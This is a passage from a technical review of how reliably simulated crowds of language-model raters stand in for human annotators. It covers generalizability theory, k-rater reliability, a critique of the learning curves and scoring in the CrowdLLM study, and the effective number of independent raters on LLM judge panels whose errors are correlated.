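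The theory also separates absolute error, which matters when the score itself matters, from relative error, which matters when only the ranking does. As Shavelson and Webb explain, a hard test form lowers everyone's score equally and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Similarly, five harsh raters who rate every comment shift all the averages together. Without that shift and the constant bias, the typical error in the worked example is 0.54. If each item gets five new raters, their severities no longer cancel and the error rises to 0.60. Keeping the same raters throughout is therefore better for ranking comments, while changing them is better for estimating the overall level.

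Whether adding items or adding raters helps more depends on the variance components. Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) works through a Californian science assessment in which three trained raters scored students on five practical tasks. The raters hardly differed, but students who did well on one task often did badly on another. Five tasks with three raters gave a reliability of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted reliability for ten tasks with one rater is 0.82, even though that design needs fewer ratings. More raters could not replace more tasks in this assessment, because reliability with five tasks would stop at about 0.75 even with unlimited raters.

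Scores from language models can behave in the opposite way. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine models judged the answers of 42 AI systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Each judge favoured some systems over others, and scoring more items did not remove this preference. On one set of prompts, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 items to match the reliability of two judges with 30. On the other three sets, one judge could not match two at any number of items. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores, these preferences almost disappeared and one judge was enough. The components therefore depend on the task and rating format, so a researcher can't reuse them from another study without checking.

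Estimating the variance components also requires distinct raters. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of these estimates the theory's Achilles heel. If rater severities follow a bell curve, the severity variance estimated from five raters has a standard error of about 71 per cent of the true variance, even with unlimited items. With 50 raters, the standard error is about 20 per cent.

### What the noise contains

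The noise term in the four-part model includes both raters' stable reactions to particular kinds of item and their mistakes. One person may be unusually offended by jokes about religion but not by swearing, and would give the same ratings next month, while another may have clicked the wrong button.

Ahn and colleagues separated these sources of variance using a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. A general tendency to answer high or low, which corresponds to severity, accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variance in people's answers around the question averages. Stable reactions to particular questions accounted for 54.8 per cent, and the remaining 38.8 per cent changed between occasions.

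Severity therefore accounts for a much smaller share of the variance between raters in that survey than in the worked example, where it accounts for 36 per cent. With the survey's proportions and the same total variance, the standard error of the bias would be 0.128 with 100 items and five raters, 0.115 with 1,000 items and the same five raters, and 0.055 with 100 items and 50 raters. Adding distinct raters still reduces the error more than adding items does, but the difference is smaller than in the worked example. The survey covered many unrelated topics, and severity's share is probably larger when everyone rates one kind of comment on one scale.

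The split also limits what a researcher gains by asking the same persona about the same item repeatedly, because repetition averages out the random part but not the persona's stable reaction to the item. If the noise in the worked example divides in the survey's proportions, asking five raters an unlimited number of times would lower the RMSE from 0.63 to 0.59, as would asking seven raters once each.

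### k-rater reliability

Researchers had an older answer to the question of how many raters make an average dependable. Suppose the true averages of the items have variance σ_true² and a single rating has error variance σ_error². The reliability of one rating is R₁ = σ_true²/(σ_true² + σ_error²). Averaging k independent ratings divides the error variance by k, and rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

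R_k = k × R₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × R₁].

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that anyone who uses averaged ratings should report k-rater reliability (R_k), the chance-adjusted agreement between two separate crowds' aggregated ratings, because the agreement between single raters understates how dependable the averages are. To measure R_k, they repeated a well-known task twice, in which 13 people rate the similarity of each of 353 word pairs. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The Spearman-Brown formula, given only two ratings per pair, closely matched the measured reliability for averages of up to 13 ratings.

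Agreement between single raters was only 0.29 for the offensiveness ratings of Pei and Jurgens, so the formula gives a reliability of about 0.78 for averages of nearly nine ratings. Reaching 0.90 would take about 22 ratings. Both figures treat Krippendorff's alpha as R₁, which is an approximation.

A reliable average can still be wrong. Suppose the human averages in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1 across items and are unrelated to the simulator's errors. The reliability of the simulated ratings rises from 0.54 with one rater to 0.98 with 50, but the RMSE is still 0.47. The shared item errors raise the reliability because every simulated crowd repeats them.

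The formula also applies only to averages of numerical ratings. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, let alone for the full distribution of answers. The formula counts disagreement only as error, so a simulator whose raters all give an item the same rating has perfect reliability with one rater, while a faithful simulator, whose raters disagree as people do, scores lower. A reliable average does not guarantee a reliable histogram. With 13 raters, if 40 per cent of the population would choose a certain rating, the share who choose it in the sample has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

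### Items for scoring and items for training

More items can reduce the simulator's error if they are used to train it as well as score it, because training on the human answers can correct its mistakes. If training halved both the constant bias and the typical item error in the worked example, the RMSE with unlimited raters would fall from 0.45 to 0.22. Seven raters from the trained simulator would then have a lower RMSE than an unlimited number from the untrained one.

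Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, 2025) trained models on how different groups of Americans had answered 3,229 survey questions, then tested them on new questions. On one test set, fine-tuning Llama-3-70B, the largest model, reduced the average Wasserstein distance between its predictions and the human answers from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094. A fresh sample of the human respondents was 0.031 from the original. These models output probabilities directly, so the improvement must come from a smaller mismatch between the model's distribution and the human one.

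The benefit depends on how well the training carries over to new items. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that trained models performed better on new countries than on new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined two models trained on individual people's survey answers, and neither matched the question averages more closely than its untrained version. In one of them, however, the spread of answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, so the same training data can improve a simulator's spread without improving its averages.

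## Learning curves from crowdsourced rating data

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as it gets more data. The most detailed learning curves for a simulated crowd come from CrowdLLM, Lin and colleagues' system, which adds a small trained generator to a language model. They plotted its error against the number of items, distinct raters, total ratings and raters per item. Every curve levels off at a fairly small number. However, several of these numbers may reflect a single effect, and other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with them, so the curves may not show that a modest dataset is enough.

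### How CrowdLLM produces a rating

CrowdLLM first draws a profile for each simulated rater, consisting of gender, age, race, occupation and education. It then prompts Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open language model from Google, for a reference answer. Training leaves this model unchanged. The prompt describes the item and the rating scale but not the rater, so all the simulated raters start from the same reference answer. CrowdLLM combines eight answers into one, though Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the eight should be almost identical.

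The differences between raters come from the generator, a small neural network of a type called a variational autoencoder. It takes the item's text and the rater's profile, computes the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and draws a personal bias from that distribution. A component called the blender then adds the bias to the reference answer:

rating = reference answer + personal bias + noise.

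If the language model rates a comment 3 and the generator draws a bias of −0.8 for one rater and +0.4 for another, the two ratings are about 2.2 and 3.4. CrowdLLM pools such ratings into an average or a distribution.

Training adjusts only the generator and the blender. The training objective includes the squared difference between a real person's rating and the rating of the simulated person with the same profile. On its own, this term would push each simulated rater towards the average for people with that profile and remove most of the disagreement. Another term counters this by pulling the distribution of biases towards a fixed random distribution.

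This design should need little human data because the language model already provides a rating for every item, so the generator only has to learn corrections. If the model's ratings are simply too harsh, a few human ratings will be enough to show that. Learning how different kinds of people react to particular comments should take many more ratings, from many different people.

### Results on two datasets

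The curves use two datasets that Pei and Jurgens collected. Offensiveness contains 13,036 ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments. QA Difficulty contains 4,576 ratings of 1,000 questions, 305 of which had no answer in the passage. For QA Difficulty, people read a passage, answered a question by highlighting part of the text, and then rated the question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Lin and colleagues count 263 raters for Offensiveness and 458 for QA Difficulty, while Pei and Jurgens count 262 and 459. Each person rated about 50 comments or 10 questions.

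Lin and colleagues trained CrowdLLM on the responses of 80 per cent of the raters and kept the other 20 per cent for testing. They compared it with random ratings, three ways of prompting Gemma, and the generator on its own. In the self-consistency method, each answer is the majority vote of several answers from the model.

| Method | Offensiveness: MAE | RMSE | Wasserstein distance | QA Difficulty: MAE | RMSE | Wasserstein distance |
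|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| Gemma, plain prompt | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Gemma, personas | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, self-consistency | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Generator alone | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| CrowdLLM | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

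CrowdLLM has the lowest error in every column. Its lead is large on Offensiveness, but on QA Difficulty its MAE is only 0.03 lower than self-consistency's, and most of the improvement there is in the distribution.

The MAE and RMSE in the table compare plain averages, and CrowdLLM's advantage doesn't hold for every way of pooling the ratings. Lin and colleagues also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates how reliable each rater is and gives reliable raters more weight. Under Dawid-Skene, CrowdLLM's MAE rises to 1.00 on Offensiveness, compared with 0.69 for personas, and is 1.49 on QA Difficulty, compared with 0.98 for self-consistency. The method assumes that each item has a correct answer, so it may be treating CrowdLLM's added disagreement as error.

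Because Lin and colleagues split the raters rather than the items, the training data contain about seven other people's ratings of each comment. The test therefore measures how well CrowdLLM predicts new people's reactions to comments that were in its training data. A simple baseline without a language model would predict that the new people give the average of those seven ratings. If the test uses only the held-out ratings, this baseline would have an RMSE about 11 per cent above that of a perfect simulator, because most of the error would come from the small number of held-out ratings. The published comparison doesn't include this baseline.

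Lin and colleagues ran a harder test on Amazon ratings of beauty products and musical instruments, holding out 20 per cent of the products. On the beauty products, CrowdLLM had an MAE of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for the next best method. Each beauty product had about 25 ratings, so if the ratings of one product have a standard deviation of about 1.3 stars, even a perfect simulator would have an MAE of 0.21. There may therefore be little left to improve. Lin and colleagues published no learning curves for these products.

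### Where the curves level off

The appendix gives curves of MAE, RMSE and Wasserstein distance for CrowdLLM and for the generator alone. Both improve with more items until about 100 to 200, and CrowdLLM levels off earlier, at around 20 to 100. With more distinct raters, errors fall substantially up to about 20 to 50 and level off for CrowdLLM at 50 to 100. Adding ratings helps most up to 1,000 or 2,000, and the curves flatten beyond 2,000 to 5,000. For raters per item, the largest gain is from one to two or three, and CrowdLLM levels off at two to four. Its Wasserstein distance on Offensiveness stops changing after three.

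The generator alone has higher errors throughout and generally takes longer to level off. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that CrowdLLM uses data efficiently. CrowdLLM's lower errors support this claim more than its early plateaus do, since a simulator with a large uncorrected mismatch also levels off early. A more direct measure of efficiency would be the number of ratings CrowdLLM needs to match the error the generator reaches with all the data.

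Lin and colleagues do not report what they held fixed while varying each count, or how they decided that a curve had levelled off. They also do not make clear whether the counts refer to human ratings used for training, human ratings used for scoring, or simulated ratings. Each range usually covers both datasets and all three measures. Their published code comes with instructions for reproducing the main tables and charts, but not the appendix curves.

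Arithmetic rules out some readings and makes others unlikely. The held-out group contains only about 53 Offensiveness raters, so the raters on a curve that runs to 100 can't all come from that group. QA Difficulty has 4.6 human ratings per question on average, so a curve that runs to eight raters per question probably includes simulated raters, at least at its upper end. QA Difficulty also has only 4,576 human ratings in total, so a plateau at 5,000 ratings can't be based on those alone.

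The item curve is also hard to reconcile with the curve for total ratings. Scoring more items doesn't lower the expected error, so a real decline would have to come from training on more items. But 20 comments have only about 170 ratings in total. If those were enough to train CrowdLLM for all 1,500 comments, the curve for total ratings should flatten before 2,000 ratings.

The item curve may instead flatten because averaging over more comments makes the MAE less noisy. On Offensiveness, an MAE of 0.45 and an RMSE of 0.59 imply that the absolute errors on individual comments have a standard deviation of about 0.38. The MAE therefore varies widely when computed from one comment, but its standard error falls to about 0.09 over 20 comments and about 0.04 over 100. A curve drawn from one random selection of comments at each size would appear to stabilise somewhere in that range even if the extra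 comments did not improve the simulator. Such a curve would be as likely to start too low as too high, so a consistent fall over many selections would count against this explanation.

### Three counts that rise together

On Offensiveness, the other three plateaus (raters, total ratings and raters per item) are nearly equivalent. Each rater gave about 50 ratings, so 50 to 100 raters supply about 2,500 to 5,000 ratings, or 1.7 to 3.3 for each of the 1,500 comments. These figures match the reported plateaus for total ratings and raters per item.

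The table converts each reported range into a total number of human ratings. It assumes that each selected item or rater keeps all its ratings, and that the number of raters per item applies to the whole dataset.

| Count | Where CrowdLLM levels off | Equivalent ratings, Offensiveness | Equivalent ratings, QA Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 20–100 | 170–870 | 90–460 |
| Distinct raters | 50–100 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–1,000 |
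| Total ratings | 2,000–5,000 | 2,000–5,000 | 2,000–5,000 |
| Raters per item | 2–4 | 3,000–6,000 | 2,000–4,000 |

Unless Lin and colleagues held the total number of ratings fixed, their Offensiveness rater curve may only show the same effect as the ratings curve. It would look the same if 2,500 ratings from ten people were as useful as 2,500 from fifty. Sampling theory suggests that the ratings from ten people are less useful, but this curve can't confirm that.

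QA Difficulty could help show whether the total number of ratings or the number of people matters, because its raters answered only ten questions each. Its rater curve should level off at 200 to 500 raters if total ratings matter, but at 50 to 100 if the number of people does. Taken literally, the published ranges put the plateau at 50 to 100 raters for both datasets, which favours the number of people. But those raters gave only 500 to 1,000 ratings in total. If that was enough, a random 1,000 ratings from several hundred raters should have been enough too, and the ratings curve should have flattened before 2,000. The published ranges are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

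*Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024), a study of models that predict individual raters' answers, observes that few researchers have examined the trade-offs between more raters, more ratings and more training examples.

### Training on two raters, or on nine ratings

Lin and colleagues also trained CrowdLLM on data from 1 per cent of the human raters, around 100 responses. Its MAE was close to that of the version trained on all the training data. On Offensiveness, 1 per cent of the training group is about two people, who would indeed have supplied about 100 ratings between them.

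This is hard to reconcile with a plateau at 50 to 100 raters. If two people's ratings train CrowdLLM almost as well as 210 people's, the error can't also fall substantially as the number of training raters grows from 1 to 50. The rater curve's horizontal axis might instead show the number of simulated raters, as it does in the chart with the 1 per cent result. In that case, the plateau wouldn't show how many people to recruit. It might not show much about the simulator either, since even a perfect simulator's error would level off at a similar number when measured against nine human ratings per item. But Lin and colleagues attribute the fall in the rater curve to diverse perspectives improving data quality, which sounds more like a claim about human training data.

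Whether two raters could be enough depends on how much people differ in severity. In the earlier worked example, severities had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and a correction learned from two people with 50 ratings each would typically be wrong by about 0.43 points. Adding that error would raise CrowdLLM's RMSE on Offensiveness from 0.59 to about 0.73, which should be visible on a chart. If severity accounted for as little of the variance as it did in the general survey by Ahn and colleagues, the correction would be wrong by about 0.21 points. The RMSE would then rise only to about 0.63, which most readers would call comparable to 0.59.

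The 1 per cent result could also depend on which two people were sampled. Training on two unusually harsh raters would make CrowdLLM's ratings harsh too. Repeating the training with many pairs would show how much the error varies, and the error for the worst pairs would be at least as informative as the average error.

Even if the result holds for most pairs, it concerns MAE, which measures only the average rating. Two raters can cover at most 100 of the 1,500 comments and have only two profiles. The generator can learn from such data that Gemma generally rates comments too high or too low, but very little about how older and younger people differ or about comments that split opinion. So if the full training data barely improved the MAE, most of CrowdLLM's gain in MAE probably comes from correcting the general level of Gemma's ratings. That correction would be useful and need little data,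 but it would not show that 100 responses are enough to reproduce human disagreement.

In a more extreme test, Lin and colleagues trained the generator on only nine instances, their usual word for individual ratings. They then counted how many simulated raters it took to bring the average within a given distance of the human rating. With a tolerance of 0.1 points on Offensiveness, 1,337 instances still needed more than eight simulated raters, which was worse than with a fully trained generator but better than with none. With tolerances of 0.3 and 0.4, many instances needed only two to six.

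The fully trained generator in this comparison learned from more than 13,000 instances. If these are ratings, they include nearly all of the 13,036 in the dataset, and therefore the held-out raters' answers. Part of its advantage over the nine-rating generator would then come from training on the test data.

Without a generator, adding simulated raters hardly helped. On QA Difficulty, 750 instances needed more than eight raters at a tolerance of 0.3, and 742 did at 0.4. The nine ratings seem to have helped by moving the raters' shared answer closer to people's, which fits the idea of a general correction, but a correction based on only nine ratings would be very noisy. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of nine independent ratings has a standard error of a third of a point. The error would be larger if all nine came from one person.

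### How few human ratings remain for scoring

Holding out 20 per cent of the raters for testing leaves very few human ratings for each item. On Offensiveness, about 53 held-out people gave about 2,600 ratings, or 1.7 per comment. On QA Difficulty, about 92 gave about 915 ratings, fewer than one per question. These figures are inferred from the size of the split, since Lin and colleagues do not report test ratings per item. If all items had similar numbers of ratings before the split, about one comment in seven and more than a third of the questions would have no held-out rating. Of the questions that had any, nearly two-thirds would have exactly one.

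A single rating represents a distribution poorly. On the worked item from the earlier sections, a faithful simulator needed three simulated raters to score better than a crowd that always answers 3. The same arithmetic applies to human raters. If only one or two people rated the item, the simulator scores worse than that crowd even with unlimited simulated raters.

Scoring against one or two people therefore favours a simulator with too little disagreement, which is the fault CrowdLLM is meant to correct. If this reading of the split is right, about 70% of the scored comments and more than 90% of the scored questions would have only one or two human ratings.

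The reported distances are lower than this reading would lead one to expect.

| | Offensiveness | QA Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdLLM, as reported | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Perfect simulator of the worked item, scored on held-out ratings | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Perfect simulator of the worked item, scored on all human ratings | 0.41 | 0.60 |

People may have agreed more about the real comments and questions than about the worked item, which would lower the floors. But there are also signs that the scoring used more than the held-out ratings. On QA Difficulty, only about 640 questions should have a held-out rating, yet 750 instances needed more than eight raters. This is possible if each instance is a single rating, but not if each is a question.

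The self-consistency scores support the same conclusion. When every simulated rater gives the same answer, the Wasserstein distance exceeds the absolute error of the mean only if people's ratings of the item fall on both sides of that answer. On QA Difficulty, self-consistency had a Wasserstein distance of 1.01 and an MAE of 0.68. If its answers to each question were nearly identical, as expected from repeated majority votes, this gap of 0.33 is hard to produce with one or two human ratings per question and is about what four or five would give.

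If the reference distribution included all the human ratings, it was much less noisy, but about 80 per cent of it was also training data. The scores of CrowdLLM and the generator would then partly measure how well they fit ratings they had already seen, while the prompted versions of Gemma would have no such advantage. Lin and colleagues describe the held-out responses as the test data, so it is only a guess that the reference included all the ratings. Publishing the number of human ratings behind each item's score would show whether it did.

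A distance of 0.51 can't show how close CrowdLLM is to human performance without a comparison between two groups of people of the same sizes. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, because they are all compared with the same reference. A bonus for narrow distributions can't explain all of CrowdLLM's lead. Gemma with a plain prompt also gives narrow distributions, but it scores 1.13 on Offensiveness because its average ratings are too far from people's for the bonus to make up the difference.

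### Learning curves with a fixed budget

Other researchers have separated at least some of these counts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measures how reliably repeated studies rank the same systems. One experiment kept the total number of ratings fixed and compared studies that had one rating for each of n documents with studies that had two ratings for each of n/2 documents. Rating more documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings. The experiment also equalised the number of ratings that two simulated studies would share by chance, because shared ratings inflate the agreement between studies.

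*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting how a panel of people will label emotions. In simulations with fixed budgets, spreading labels evenly over the items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The study also measured how much each extra label on the same item improved the predictions, using a score that penalises giving a low probability to the label people chose.

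| Dataset | Improvement from the first extra label | Improvement from the second |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.583 | 0.221 |
| M3ED | 0.578 | 0.184 |
| EmoWOZ | 0.180 | 0.069 |

The second label brings between 32 and 38 per cent as much improvement as the first in all three datasets, although the size of the improvement differs by a factor of three. This makes it more believable that CrowdLLM's curve for raters per item flattens early. But the improvement from a second label is still substantial, and according to the study, curves fitted to sparse data can have the wrong shape. The study's findings are also not presented as a rule for every annotation project.

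Both of these experiments trade off the number of items against the number of ratings per item. Their results are consistent with the earlier finding that more items can't replace more distinct raters, because a study can spread its ratings over many items and still use many different people. The best balance also depends on the study's purpose. A single rating per document may be enough to rank systems, but it can't show how opinions on that document vary.

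Learning curves for rating distributions require datasets with many ratings per item. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) trained models to predict label distributions while varying the number of labels per item from 1 to 100. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) started with 100 raters per item and drew subsets of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. It compared models trained on the resulting label shares with models trained only on the majority label. Because the items stayed the same, the curves show the effect of collecting more ratings per item, though the total number of ratings also grew.

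The 2026 study also defines the plateau. It expresses each result as a percentage of the improvement over majority labels achieved with all 100 raters, so a reader can choose 90 or 95 per cent and look up the number of raters. Each point is the average of 25 runs, which combine five random samples of raters with five random starts of the model. The main finding, stated in the title, is that the number of raters at which the gains run out depends on the measure. Most of the ranges reported for CrowdLLM cover MAE, RMSE and Wasserstein distance together, so they could hide real differences between these measures.

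A similar design could separate the effect of the number of raters from that of the number of ratings in CrowdLLM's training data. With a fixed total of 1,000 Offensiveness ratings, one version could train on 50 ratings from each of 20 people and another on 10 ratings from each of 100 people. With the severities and noise of the earlier worked example, the estimate of how harshly people rate overall would typically be wrong by about 0.14 points with 20 people and 0.07 with 100. With the smaller differences in severity from the general survey, the errors would be about 0.07 and 0.04. Differences this small would be easy to miss in a single run, so the experiment would need many random samples of raters. The repeated runs would take little computing time. By Lin and colleagues' timings, training and testing take about five minutes per dataset on one graphics card, and the language-model answers,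 which take two hours to generate, can be reused because the language model never changes.

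## Experiments on how much simulated raters differ from one another

A hundred simulated raters who all give the same answer are no more useful than one. The number a researcher needs therefore depends on how much the raters differ, and on whether those differences make the crowd's ratings more like people's. Lin and colleagues varied the differences between CrowdLLM's raters in two experiments, and other researchers have measured how similar language models' answers are.

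### Varied and fixed profiles

In the first experiment, Lin and colleagues generated more and more simulated raters for each crowdsourced item. They counted an item as resolved when the error of the crowd's average fell below 0.5 points. In one version every rater had a newly drawn profile, and in the other all the raters had the same profile. The share of resolved items rose steadily with the number of raters when profiles varied, but it was much lower and did not rise when all the raters shared a profile. Lin and colleagues conclude that CrowdLLM's improvement comes more from the diversity of its profiles than from the number of raters.

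CrowdLLM's design makes this result almost inevitable. Its raters share a reference answer and differ mainly in their personal biases, which depend on their profiles. CrowdLLM can also average several draws of each rater's bias (ten during training), which removes most of the randomness. Raters with the same profile therefore give nearly the same rating, so adding more of them provides little new information.

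The experiment confirms that repeated answers from one persona can't replace new personas, but it doesn't show that the details in the profiles matter. To test this, a third version could give each rater a random bias unrelated to age, occupation or education. If it resolved as many items, any source of variation would be enough. The result for a fixed profile also depends on which profile is used, since a rater with average opinions would resolve more items than an unusually harsh one.

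The share of resolved items can level off well below 100 per cent even for a perfect simulator, because the human average is only an estimate. Suppose nine people rated each item, and opinion on each split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, as in the worked item from the earlier sections. A perfect simulator would then resolve about 37 per cent of the items with one simulated rater, 74 per cent with 20 and 83 per cent with an unlimited number.

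A voting study by Lin and colleagues shows more clearly what happens when simulated people don't differ. They used data from Zurich, where 180 participants each chose five of 24 projects, and compared the simulated and real vote counts for each project.

| Simulated voters | MAE, in votes per project |
|---|---|
| Gemma, plain prompt | 11.92 |
| Gemma, personas | 10.00 |
| Random choices | 5.00 |
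| CrowdLLM | 4.00 |

The test set was 36 people, a fifth of the voters. If 36 simulated voters all chose the same five projects of average popularity, the MAE would be 11.9, so the plain prompt did about as well as a single voter copied 36 times. Random voters had half the error of the personas only because they spread their votes. They also came fairly close to CrowdLLM, so most of CrowdLLM's advantage over the prompted models could come from spreading votes, and a smaller part from spreading them correctly.

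Lin and colleagues then switched CrowdLLM's sources of variation on one at a time. With all of them off, every voter voted the same way. When beliefs could vary, the votes spread out, though several projects still received very few. Adding the random noise in the final step brought the counts closer to the real ones.

### An artificial population

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues wanted to control how much raters disagree, which is impossible with real people. They treated the simulated raters from the version of CrowdLLM trained on the Offensiveness data as the real population, and generated datasets from it with different numbers of raters and questions per rater. They also varied the diversity of the raters' beliefs and the random noise in their answers, setting each to a standard deviation of 0, 1 or 2.

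For each dataset, the researchers trained a new copy of CrowdLLM on 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. At test time, 20 simulated raters answered each question and CrowdLLM averaged their answers. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times from different random starting points.

With high belief diversity, MAE began to settle only at roughly 800 annotations, whatever the noise level. With moderate diversity, about ten raters answering five or ten questions each were enough for good results. CrowdLLM's error was lowest with no diversity and no noise. When answers were noisy but raters' beliefs did not differ, MAE rose as more raters were added to the training data.

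The figure of 800 is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues get it by multiplying the 20 simulated raters at test time by 40 questions each. But the horizontal axis of their plots shows the number of raters in the training data, and the number of simulated raters per test question was always 20, so the point where the curve flattens can't show how many test-time answers are needed. The plateau might instead lie at 20 training raters with 40 questions each, which also makes 800, but this is a guess.

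If 800 does refer to training data, high diversity needed 8 to 16 times as many ratings as the 50 to 100 needed for moderate diversity. Averaging alone predicts a smaller difference. Doubling the standard deviation of beliefs quadruples their variance, so the same precision takes four times as many raters, or fewer if the answers are also noisy. Either CrowdLLM needs extra data to learn from a divided population, or "begins to settle" was a stricter standard than "good results".

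The rise in error with no diversity is also puzzling. Lin and colleagues explain that uniform beliefs make the raters' errors reinforce one another, but this happens only when raters share the same errors, and noise drawn separately for each rating should average out. The rise may instead come from cutting off ratings at the ends of the scale. If everyone believes a comment deserves a 1, and any noisy answer below 1 counts as 1, the average at the highest noise level would be about 1.8. With more training raters, CrowdLLM would learn this wrong value more precisely.

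A larger limitation is that CrowdLLM was trained to imitate artificial people it had generated itself. These people and the new simulator share the same reference answers from Gemma, so Gemma's mistakes about a comment are treated as correct. The study therefore leaves out the item errors that all simulated raters share, and its results are probably too optimistic for real crowds. Researchers also can't choose moderate diversity, because it is a property of the people being simulated.

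### Why diversity is subtracted from error

Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for diversity, based on an identity from research on ensembles of neural networks. Let h be the mean human rating of an item, s₁ to s_R the simulated ratings, and s̄ their average. Then

(h − s̄)² = (1/R) × Σᵣ (h − sᵣ)² − (1/R) × Σᵣ (sᵣ − s̄)².

The left side is the squared error of the crowd's average. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual raters. The second is the crowd's diversity, the average squared distance of its raters from their own average. Diversity is subtracted, so increasing it reduces the crowd's error only if the average individual error rises by less than diversity does.

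Three small crowds show why it doesn't. Each rates the worked item, for which the human mean is 3.

| Simulated ratings | Average | Individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

The crowd in the second row is more diverse than the first, but its ratings spread around the same wrong value. Individual error rises by as much as diversity, so the crowd's error stays at 1. The raters in the third row are individually no more accurate than those in the first, but some rate too low and others too high, so their errors cancel. Diversity reduces the error of the average only when individual error does not rise as much.

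Wasserstein distance falls in the second row even though the average doesn't improve, because people disagree about this item and the raters in the second crowd at least disagree with one another a little.

Lin and colleagues then split the individual error into four parts: the spread of people's ratings, the noise in each person's answer, the gap between each person and the matching simulated rater, and the noise in the simulated answers. Adding diversity gives five terms, but this version leaves out the products that appear when a sum is squared, so it is not an identity. Suppose N people and N simulated raters all have the same average opinion, with independent noise of variance 1. The expected squared gap between the two groups' averages is 2/N, but the five terms add up to 2 for any N, so the formula would imply that a larger crowd never reduces the error.

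This affects one of their conclusions. They use the five terms to derive when CrowdLLM should beat the plain language model, and find that the more diverse the biases are, the further the average bias can be from the correction the model needs. But more diverse biases don't allow this when the error is that of the crowd's mean. If the model's answer is 4 and people average 3, a crowd whose biases average +0.2 will average 4.2, which is further from people's average than the model's answer was, however much the raters differ.

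### The effective number of raters

The correlation between raters' errors shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose each of R raters has an error with variance σ², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum contains R variances of σ² and R(R − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by R² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (R − 1)ρ] / R.

With independent raters it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters, the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

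effective number = R / [1 + (R − 1)ρ].

The effective number of raters equals R when ρ is 0, and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. Raters with a fixed profile have a ρ close to 1. For any ρ between 0 and 1, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as the crowd grows.

| Raters | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.206 | ρ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
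| 100 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| unlimited | 20.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between simulated raters' errors means that a crowd of any size is worth at most 20 independent raters. In the worked example for the earlier four-part model of error, the correlation comes from mistakes that all simulated raters share about an item. These mistakes have a variance of 0.16, out of a total of 1.16 once the constant bias is excluded. The correlation is therefore 0.14, and any number of personas is worth at most about seven independent raters.

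The effective number doesn't reflect constant bias, because a correlation stays the same when all the ratings are too high or too low by the same amount.

### Panels of model judges

The best measurements of ρ come from panels of language-model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The judges' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On two other datasets they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48.

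The first five judges already gave an effective number of 1.96. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than its best member's 71.8 per cent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) made ten judges by giving each of five open models two prompts. The judges chose the better response in each of 1,133 pairs. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as one about a laptop stand's colour.

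| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | about 2.6 | 2.8 |

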